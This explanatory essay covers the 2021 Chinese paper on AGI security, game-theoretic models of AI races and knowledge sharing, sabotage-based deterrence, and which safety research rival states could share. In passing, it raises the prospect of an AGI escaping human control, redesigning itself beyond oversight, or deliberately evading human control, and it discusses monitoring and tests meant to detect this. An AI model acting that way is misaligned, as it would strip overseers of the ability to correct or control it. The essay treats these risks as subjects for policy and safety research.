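# International cooperation and the training of researchers as preparation for artificial general intelligence

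## What the 2021 Chinese proposal asked for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Researchers who worry about AGI mainly fear that people could misuse it or that it could act against its makers' intentions. Safety research is meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm in either way, while capabilities research concerns what AI systems can do. The two are not sharply separated, because a method that makes a model easier to steer may also make it more useful. Researchers call this side effect of safety research capability spillover.

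Two common proposals for preparing for AGI are for countries to cooperate on safety research and to train more researchers. Countries can cooperate by coordination (each pursues agreed goals separately) or by collaboration (they do the work jointly). *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is an early Chinese statement of both proposals. It covers them in three paragraphs near the end of its seven pages and leaves out most of the detail needed to act on them.

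### Strong AI and anquan

The Chinese title uses 强人工智能, literally "strong artificial intelligence", where the English title uses AGI. English readers may know that phrase from the American philosopher John Searle, who used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. He argued against it with the Chinese Room thought experiment (summarised in Trinity College Dublin's *ai and understanding*), in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for exchanging one string of symbols for another, and so answers like a Chinese speaker without understanding a word.

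Chinese technical writers mostly use "strong AI" to mean a level of ability, whatever their views on minds. Bin Liu uses it as another name for AGI in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"* (2021). Zeng and Sun gave survey respondents a slightly wider definition in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), covering both human-level AI and superintelligence, which surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. From here on, "strong AI" means AGI.

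Searle's sense of strong AI still appears in the Chinese discussion. In *人工智能风险研究* ("AI risk research"), Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguished a strong AI that awakens to consciousness and sets out to control people from one that forms new goals of its own and acts on them. He thought the second was achievable, but the first was more a philosophical idea than a scientific one. Liu and colleagues don't make this distinction. They define AGI by the range of intelligent behaviour that one set of systems can handle, and then add that the concept emphasises consciousness.

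The word "security" in the English title can mislead, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually refers to protection against unintended harm and "security" to protection against deliberate harm. The "AGI security" of the 2021 paper therefore covers both hackers stealing data from an AGI system and an AGI system escaping human control. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses both words, "safety and security risks". A 2018 white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, uses the term more broadly. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), it covers flaws in AI and malicious uses of it, but also the use of AI to strengthen cybersecurity and public security. A Chinese call for cooperation on AI *anquan*,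 or for talent in it, may therefore concern the control of superhuman systems, the defence of networks or the work of the police, depending on the context.

### The paper and its authors

A group at Peking University published the paper in June 2021 in *Strategic Study of CAE*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Two of its seven authors, Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, were senior figures in Chinese AI. A 2018 review of the field by Wu, Yang and colleagues, *人工智能的回顾与展望*, lists Gao's affiliation as Peking University's national engineering laboratory for digital video coding. Huang is a professor of computer science and has headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit institute founded in 2018 that built one of China's first large language models. According to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang had been writing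 about machines that match or surpass the human brain since 2015, and has fairly consistently expected AGI around 2045.

Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources. The first is that nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its output, so nobody can confirm that it is pursuing only its intended objective. The second is that algorithms and hardware break down in conditions their designers did not foresee. Their examples are a European rocket that failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could hold, and a Wall Street flash crash that began with a wrong assumption. The third, which they call uncontrollability of consciousness, is an AGI that redesigns itself, with each version better at designing the next, until people can no longer follow what it does.

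Logogram notes that this list roughly matches earlier Western ones, but finds the paper "rather meandering" and in places confused. The criticism is fair. In one passage, Liu and colleagues want AGI to develop a human-like consciousness as part of making models easier to interpret, but in another they say consciousness would put AGI beyond control. They propose evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the ones that score well, as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later they judge that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult. They were too unsure of the problem to be well placed to specify which research countries should share or what students should learn.

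According to the 2021 proposal, China lags behind the international frontier in research on AGI security, and Chinese academics and companies pay more attention to developing AI than to the need for AGI security. The proposal gives no count of papers or people to support this. A survey from the same summer suggests that the shortfall was in research rather than concern. Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid questionnaires in China between May and July 2021. About 77% of respondents thought that people should develop strong AI, and about 68% thought that it poses an existential risk to humanity, so many must have held both views. Both figures were slightly higher among the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. These answers do not show whether anyone was working on the risk. The sample was also loosely drawn, since the survey spread partly through WeChat and fewer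 than three in ten respondents worked in AI.

The remark describes China in 2026 less well. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings of existential risk from leading Chinese scientists. Xi Jinping has also spoken publicly about loss of control over AI. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this the first known time he has done so, though its contributors doubt that he meant quite what safety researchers mean by it. Institutions have moved more slowly. China now has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. A review by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, describes growing Chinese research attention to power-seeking by AI and to chemical and biological misuse. It describes less work on interpreting frontier models, though interpretability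 was the first item on the 2021 paper's research agenda.

### Cooperation, with Europe as the model

Section 5.4 of the paper begins by claiming that humanity must concentrate its scientific strengths to ensure that AGI serves society better. Liu and colleagues then call for stronger international cooperation and more sharing of research. They argue that sharing would improve the world's ability to respond to new situations and guarantee "the implementation and expansion of AGI applications". The first reason could fit a safety programme, but the second is about spreading the technology, and the paper does not consider that the two might conflict.

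Liu and colleagues cite Europe as a precedent. In 2018, 25 countries there signed a Declaration of Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, committing to dialogue and to an aligned approach to AI research and its application. Liu and colleagues add that EU members have used joint statements to encourage cooperation on legislation in areas such as data protection, ethical standards and data rights, and they recommend these practices to China as a reference.

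The precedent shows that governments can agree to work together on AI. It is less relevant to AGI, because it covered AI in general, and even less relevant to cooperation between rivals. Nearly all the signatories belonged to the European Union and already shared a body of law, a single market and institutions that could carry the work forward. They had little reason to fear that sharing results would give an adversary a military lead. China and the United States have no such common framework, and that fear is a major obstacle to cooperation between them.

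Section 5.4 also names no research topic, partner country or channel for the exchange, and no category of knowledge to hold back. Earlier Chinese policy writing was more specific. The conference slides *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019) quote a passage on cooperation from a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI security. The passage proposed that China set up research centres overseas, organise technical exchanges, and work with other countries on models that can be fooled by slightly altered inputs, algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect, and algorithmic bias. It also proposed that China use these contacts to track the latest research and to help move AI "from narrow intelligence to general intelligence". Negotiators could start from that list of problems, but a cautious foreign government could read the same passage as a plan for China to catch up.

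Later advocates have tended to base their case on shared danger more than on shared growth. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) proposes three measures that the two governments could at least accept or refuse: joint risk assessment, coordination against malicious actors and wider academic collaboration.

### Talent for building AGI

In section 5.5, Liu and colleagues write that the scale, speed and quality of training "are clearly unable to meet the development requirements of the field". They do not estimate the size of the shortage or the number of people then working in the field. They say universities and companies should work together to quickly produce professionals with specialised knowledge of research and development, and to cultivate entrepreneurs and operational staff with an aptitude for "commercial promotion and demand expansion".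 Their stated aim is AGI's "healthy and stable development".

This passage doesn't mention safety specialists, though the paper's title would lead a reader to expect them. The word "security" appears throughout the rest of the paper but not in section 5.5. The Chinese abstract likewise refers to 强AI研究人才, "research talent for strong AI". Taken literally, the recommendation would produce more people who build AGI and more people who sell it, which could widen the imbalance between development and security that the authors criticize in their introduction.

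The case for training people in both has to rest on the paper's other recommendations. Liu and colleagues want safeguards and codes of conduct for AI researchers and developers. They want mathematicians to explain deep learning, and they propose monitoring based on trusted computing, a computer security technique, to detect an AGI that behaves unexpectedly. They also want designers to consider security from the beginning, and they recommend that China draw on current work in law and ethics. These tasks require understanding how the systems work, and an engineer trained only to improve performance would not know how to do most of them.

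Other Chinese writers have made the point more directly. Wang argued in 2020 that AI risk should become a research field of its own, separate from AI ethics, with scientists supplying the technical detail and social scientists raising questions about society. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capabilities should advance at the same rate. He calls this the AI-45° Law, after the angle of the line on a graph of one against the other. Huang later called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted it would happen. Logogram, which reports both men's views, adds that Huang's own institute has not been a major producer of safety research.

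Section 5.5 also gives priority to local talent, although the section before it calls for pooling the strengths of all humanity. This may be partly because the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work under a project on AI security and 自主可控 (roughly "self-reliant control"), a phrase Chinese officials use for technology that does not depend on foreigners. The two aims are partly compatible, because a country needs its own experts before it can contribute much to joint research. They conflict when the best training is abroad, or when a government regards what its graduates know as a strategic asset. Liu and colleagues do not discuss either case.

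### Whether anyone should research strong AI

A plan to train researchers in strong AI assumes that people should be researching it. Two prominent Chinese computer scientists had disagreed about that in 2018, in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote on strong AI in that year's first issue, and Huang replied in the second.

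Tse quotes Zhou's position without naming the text it comes from. Zhou held that the arrival of strong AI would probably be the greatest crisis of survival humanity has faced, so serious researchers who believe their efforts will succeed "should not touch strong AI". On this argument, the more confident researchers are of success, the stronger their reason to leave the work alone. According to the 2021 paper's summary, Huang replied that humanity cannot remain satisfied with weak AI, that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence, and that the deepest scientific problems, such as consciousness, are still unsolved.

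Only the middle part of that reply addresses Zhou's point, because curiosity about consciousness does not answer a worry about survival. If others will build strong AI anyway, a careful researcher who abstains prevents nothing and leaves the work to less careful people. The disagreement therefore depends on whether restraint by some would delay the rest, which neither man could settle in 2018. Huang's view of restraint has since changed. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, and by Logogram's account he later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear.

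Liu and colleagues, including Huang, list both positions in their introduction and then proceed as if Huang's were correct. Safety research needs a weaker premise, since someone who agrees with Zhou can still want experts who test the systems that others build, or who could check whether a rival is keeping a promise not to build them. But Zhou's objection still partly applies, because people who study how to control an AGI also learn a good deal about how to build one, and some of them will take jobs building one.

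The two recommendations raise practical questions for a government or funder. Would shared knowledge make a race between countries safer, or would it mainly help the country that is behind? Is there safety research that rivals could do together without giving each other capabilities, and who would host it? For training, someone has to find out how many safety researchers there are and which kinds are missing, then find teachers and money to train the rest. Huang was thinking of a date around 2045, which would leave time to educate a generation. If there is less time, how quickly a newcomer can become useful matters a great deal.

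## When sharing knowledge makes a race safer, and when it does not

The 2021 proposal assumed that shared research would make the world safer, and there is a good case for that. Knowledge about safety is easy to reuse. Once one laboratory has worked out how to test a model for deception, another can run the same test at no loss to the first. Accidents can also cross borders. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite the influenza epidemic of 1977–1978, whose virus probably came from a research laboratory. An AGI that escaped its makers' control would threaten every country, so each has a stake in how carefully the others work. Sharing also saves effort. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that a country that receives discoveries its rival has already tested doesn't have to repeat the work or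 the mistakes.

This does not settle the matter, because countries want to win, or at least not to lose, as well as to avoid accidents, and that affects what they do with the knowledge they receive. Researchers have built a few related mathematical models of this problem. The models can't predict what China or the United States will do, but they help show which facts determine whether sharing knowledge makes the race safer.

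### A race between two teams

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

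A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Its safety level must be just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. The follower will therefore stay back as long as

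(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader sets s = Δ/e, the most caution it can take without tempting the follower to overtake. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader takes full precautions.

If the lead is Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it stays back and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised s to 0.5, the follower would expect 0.25 from staying back and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With the same lead and e = 1, the leader can raise s only to 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

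Below full safety, then, the danger depends only on the ratio of the lead to the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, because these reduce enmity. But a shared discovery that helps the follower catch up also reduces the lead. A joint programme that halves the lead must also halve the enmity to keep the danger from rising.

### News of who is ahead

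Countries can share safety methods, news of who is ahead, or evidence of danger, and each affects a race differently. Armstrong and colleagues studied news of who is ahead and found that sharing it can do harm.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners in deciding who wins. The paper compares teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 2, its formulas give an average risk of disaster of zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public.

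The reason is that a strong team that can't see its rival assumes it is probably ahead and works carefully. Only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. Once capabilities are public, even a strong team will cut corners if its rival is close behind, and close races are more common than races in which everyone is weak. The result doesn't always hold, though. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the same formulas give a 67% risk of disaster when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

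In the 2013 model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a state whose net performance (capability minus safety) is k₁ beats a rival at k₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))). They call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows it approaches the 2013 model. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10.

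More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chances of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but race to the bottom when they learn that they are close. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about m = 6, and more dangerous beyond it.

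Cold War cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of a lead in long-range missiles that they didn't have. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Honest and credible disclosure might have prevented that race. With Sputnik, however, a rival that was only slightly ahead publicly demonstrated its progress, which prompted the United States to hurry its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and some fit loosely. South Africa's secret nuclear programme is presented as a case of a country close behind a capable leader, although South Africa built six weapons while the superpowers had thousands.

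The practical advice is therefore to be open early, when nobody knows what will work, and more guarded near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers can see what extra effort will achieve. AI fits this description better in 2026 than it did in 2013, so the case for telling rivals exactly who is ahead has probably weakened.

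People who learn they are behind may also react less calmly than the states in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were falling behind, and also after their opponent had chosen it. This is reason to doubt that a laggard who can see the gap will give up. The evidence is limited because it comes from exploratory analyses and the risk in the game fell on the player who took it, whereas an AGI disaster would affect everyone.

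### Safety methods

Sharing safety methods seems less dangerous, because a method that makes a system safer at the same level of performance can increase the danger only if developers respond by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, uses a 2022 model by Robert Trager and four co-authors to explain how this might happen. If a breakthrough made many AI systems follow human values at little cost, and every company and government learned about it, the systems in use a few years later could be just as risky as before.

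In the model, each developer faces a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough moves the curve, so a developer can keep its old performance with less risk or go faster at the old level of risk. Drivers with seat belts and cyclists with helmets may likewise take more chances, which is called risk compensation. This usually reduces the benefit of a safety device without cancelling it. Competition reduces the benefit further, because a developer that keeps the whole gain as safety may lose to one that uses it to go faster. A possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes models more reliable and may have made companies more comfortable releasing more capable ones.

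The exception is a developer for which more performance is already prohibitively expensive. It can't respond to a safety improvement by increasing performance, so any improvement reduces risk. Small safety improvements are therefore most useful when developers care least about safety. If developers are limiting performance for safety's sake, only a large improvement is guaranteed to help.

It isn't obvious that developers are holding back. A commenter on the forum post *notes on risk compensation* argues that the effect needs "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers must be giving up a lot of what they could achieve if they ignored safety. The commenter didn't see this happening. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work won't lead them to take more risks.

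In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much of the gain might be lost. In the model, three labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the baseline, they use half their computing power for capabilities research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising capabilities research to 61% of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in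 risk.

On these numbers, most of the benefit of shared safety methods survives. It is still small compared with what a binding agreement on speed could do. A lab in Gan's model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning. The first term multiplies r by N because each lab counts only its own 1/N of the hazard that its speed adds, although a catastrophe would hit them all. The second term is the reward for beating the other labs. For three labs, the total is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the second term.

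A common rule ends the contest and makes the labs account for the whole hazard, so the threshold drops to r, or 0.25% a month. The race then takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would leave the risk at 47%, which may be a more realistic estimate of what an agreement could achieve. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

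The exact percentages deserve little weight. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses a similar model, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The calculations also assume that the shared methods don't increase capabilities directly. Some areas of safety research are much more likely than others to increase them, and where the effect is large, sharing also helps the follower catch up.

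### Evidence of danger

Evidence that a system is dangerous gives its developer a reason to slow down, and developers would find it harder to use such evidence than a safety method to speed up their work. Test results can still reveal something about how a system works, but usually less than a technique does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how danger affects a race between two firms. The firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the leader's distance beyond it. They may race regardless, or they may pace themselves, with the leader going a certain distance past the threshold and then pausing until either safety or its rival catches up.

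A higher hazard favours pacing, and so does faster progress on safety, although risk compensation would suggest the opposite. At intermediate hazards both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms in the model know the hazard level, but real developers have to estimate it, so shared evidence that raised both sides' estimates could change their behaviour even if the technology stayed the same. If only one side believed the evidence, it might slow down alone, which in Gan's model achieves much less than a common rule.

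In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism", 2025), Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, reaches a related view without a formal model. Qi sorts relations over AI by how serious the risk is and how easily people can identify it.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Regulation and containment: limited cooperation to prevent harm | Joint development: active cooperation |
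| **Harder to identify** | Racing and confrontation | Cautious separation, with a tendency to decouple |

Nuclear weapons are Qi's example of containment. China and the United States compete in military AI, but in 2024 their presidents both stressed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, and experts have discussed a hotline for AI incidents. Collaboration between German and Chinese firms on digital factories is an example of joint development. Qi puts the rivalry over large language models and some military uses of AI under racing, because the dangers are serious but come from complicated interactions that tests may miss. AI's electricity use falls under cautious separation, because it doesn't directly threaten anyone's security and each country mostly deals with it alone.

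Relations can move between these types. As technology improves and data accumulate, a hidden risk may become easier to identify, and rivals who were racing may start to explore limited cooperation. Loss of control over AGI would currently fall under racing, because it is very serious and hard to detect in advance. On Qi's account, better tests for loss of control would help engineers and also give rival governments a common basis for containing it.

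Even if both sides agree on what a weapon can do, they still have to agree on how serious the risk is. Qi notes that the United States stresses keeping autonomous weapons under control, while Russia puts more weight on their military advantages and resists international limits. Qi also chose each case as a typical example of its category, so they can't show how often better identification leads to cooperation.

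### The assumptions that decide the result

The models differ most on whether sharing capabilities makes a race safer. In the 2013 model, the most dangerous case is two equally capable enemies (Δ = 0), where the leader's safety falls to zero. Gan, however, finds that labs slow down to the pace a common rule would set when they publish all their capability findings at once.

The models differ in whether a team can still get ahead. In the 2013 model, a team can break a tie by skipping precautions. In Gan's ideal case, every advance reaches every lab immediately, so no lab gains a lead, and each is fully exposed to the hazard its research adds to. Gan points out that real publication comes with delays, that labs keep some research private, and that the model leaves out foreign rivals. China and the United States would be sharing under these conditions, so Gan's result is a poor argument for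 exchanging capabilities between them.

It also matters whether the rivals can make a bargain and respond when someone breaks it, which a single-round race does not allow. Stafford and Trager model a longer competition in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up the most dangerous line of research. Their precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. Cash would not work as well, because a leader that was far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and a follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When the prize is very large, however, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large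 nor too small.

Repeated dealings also change the value of secrecy. Hiding capabilities can make a one-off race safer, but according to Gan's summary of Fudenberg and Koh's results, it makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that pauses needs some assurance that its rival hasn't secretly moved ahead. Governments that expect to reach an agreement therefore have more reason to reveal their capabilities than governments that don't.

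Two further assumptions make the simple models understate the danger. The first is that diplomacy can reduce enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity is also high when winning would bring a great deal of power, even between states that don't especially dislike each other. Scientific exchanges can build trust, but they can't make AGI less valuable. The second assumption is that only the winner's precautions matter. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states spend less on safety when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit. This strengthens the case for giving safety methods to a country that is behind, provided they don't also help it catch up.

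### Deterrence instead of cooperation

Some analysts think governments should rely much less on cooperation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would not wait to find out whether the United States would dominate it or lose control of the system.

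Their alternative is deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to disable its project. They could start with spying and covert interference in training, then move to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Because large data centres are hard to hide or protect, Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists, whether or not states recognise it. States would also compete by building their own chip factories and using AI in their economies and armed forces, and would keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

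The proposal challenges the race models' assumption that a follower can win only by moving faster or taking fewer precautions. If a follower can stop the leader instead, a reckless lead is worth much less. But knowing who is ahead then creates a new danger, because it could prompt an attack. A state could also mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for a bid for dominance. Sabotage may delay development, but it doesn't help anyone learn how to build a safe system.

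A more competitive strategy would be to race for AGI openly. Its supporters see a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is best whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing makes the rival more likely to race and increases several risks, and that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning. If they are right, restraint can be in a country's own interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, making it harder to debate the dangers publicly.

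Deterrence also depends on some of the exchanges that cooperation would provide. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually examine a rival's code on site and report whether it keeps to agreed limits, without revealing the code. Both rivals would have to trust such a tool, so developing it is a task for shared safety research.

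## Which safety research rival countries can do together

A government that works with a rival on AI safety will reveal much more on some topics than on others. The usual checks on international research don't help it much in choosing a topic. Universities ask researchers to look up foreign partners on sanctions lists, consider the partners' military links and consult export-control lists. Few of these checks deal with the details of a particular technology, so an official can't use them to judge whether a joint project on watermarks for AI-generated video is riskier than one on tests of hacking ability.

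Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to fill this gap. They considered four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that takes part:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It could help the rival more than oneself, which matters most to a country that is ahead.
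- It could expose secrets outside AI. For example, a study of how much damage AI-assisted hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

They then judged how far each risk applies to four areas of research where cooperation has begun or has prominent advocates.

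| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a hostile partner an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal: it checks claims about a system and mostly doesn't improve the system | Minimal: partners can limit the checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: work on chips may reveal how they are built | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
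| **Shared protocols** | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what they all know | Minimal: partners can leave out sensitive topics | Minimal: nobody handles a partner's AI, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help capabilities research | Minimal to moderate: a rival can use the tools too, but others may notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe their existing systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or plant backdoors |
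| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate: some tests include techniques for getting more out of a model | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those techniques | Moderate: tests for weapons or hacking draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give access to a model, though abuse would probably not go unnoticed |

### Why verification and protocols come out easier

Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its computers is true. It differs from evaluation in how much the checker learns. An evaluator might try to find out what data a developer trained a model on, while a verifier only checks whether the developer used a particular dataset. A verifier could also check a claim about how much computing power a training run used, or whether a published audit is accurate.

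Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as company safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and rules for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. Cryptography is a precedent, since countries have agreed on international standards while keeping their secure implementations private.

In both areas, partners can decide beforehand what each will learn. That is harder with evaluations, because they are meant to discover something unknown. Evaluators also want to see the most a model can do, and the techniques they use to find out can be useful to developers. Telling language models to "think step by step" improved their performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models.

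The ratings differ less than the division into easier and harder areas suggests. None is higher than moderate, and verification and evaluations differ by at most half a step on each risk. Projects within an area can differ more than that. Testing whether a model produces biased text needs no national secrets, while designing a verification device for an AI chip may require close knowledge of the chip. Officials would do better to assess each project for the four risks than to approve or reject a whole area.

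Another reason protocols get low ratings is that they contain little that is new. A shared definition of an incident would help governments compare their records, but it can't supply a missing method for controlling AGI. Verification could add more, and much of the research is still to be done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that most of the main technical problems in verification were getting little or no work in early 2025. These problems are unusual because inspectors have to assume that a state, its chip makers and its cloud companies may all be colluding to deceive them. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one line of hardware research and were expected to add $2 million to $10 million for related work.

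*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) agrees that many of the ideal verification tools don't exist yet, but argues that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. However, inspections can expose secrets, because a visitor who comes to count chips can also see the security systems. The missing tools would let countries check each other while revealing less, which is a good reason for rivals to develop them together. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that a partner would struggle to hide a backdoor.

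### What the ratings leave out

Bucknall and colleagues based the ratings on expert judgement and didn't measure how much past collaborations had leaked or how much they had advanced AI. All 22 authors gave Western affiliations, and Chinese experts might worry more about foreign inspectors in their data centres. The four areas also leave out a good deal. For example, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) finds that American and Chinese policy documents overlap on using AI for safety, such as to predict cyber threats.

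The largest omission in Bucknall and colleagues' analysis is the benefits of cooperation, which they leave for later research. A project with moderate risks may be a better choice than one with minimal risks if it does much more to prevent a disaster. This largely explains why some writers in 2026 favour work on evaluations. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that one of the most valuable results of talks would be sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want the two governments to exchange testing methods, including those for hacking and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

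These tests are the most likely to expose secrets. Sheehan accepts that testing for a capability can be close to building it, and would move to general approaches if the details proved too risky. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude Chinese access to American models from the talks, which removes much of the danger in joint testing. Their proposal is closer to exchanging findings than to doing research together.

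RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It points out that developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it.

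*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a broader view of what rivals can share. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It cites Bucknall and colleagues and lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest. It also suggests that competitors could share carefully defined thresholds for unacceptable risk. The support of so many companies matters politically, but the document isn't an independent test of the ratings, because the Singapore group didn't score the risks of each area and several people worked on both documents, including Bucknall and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

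### What earlier rivals shared

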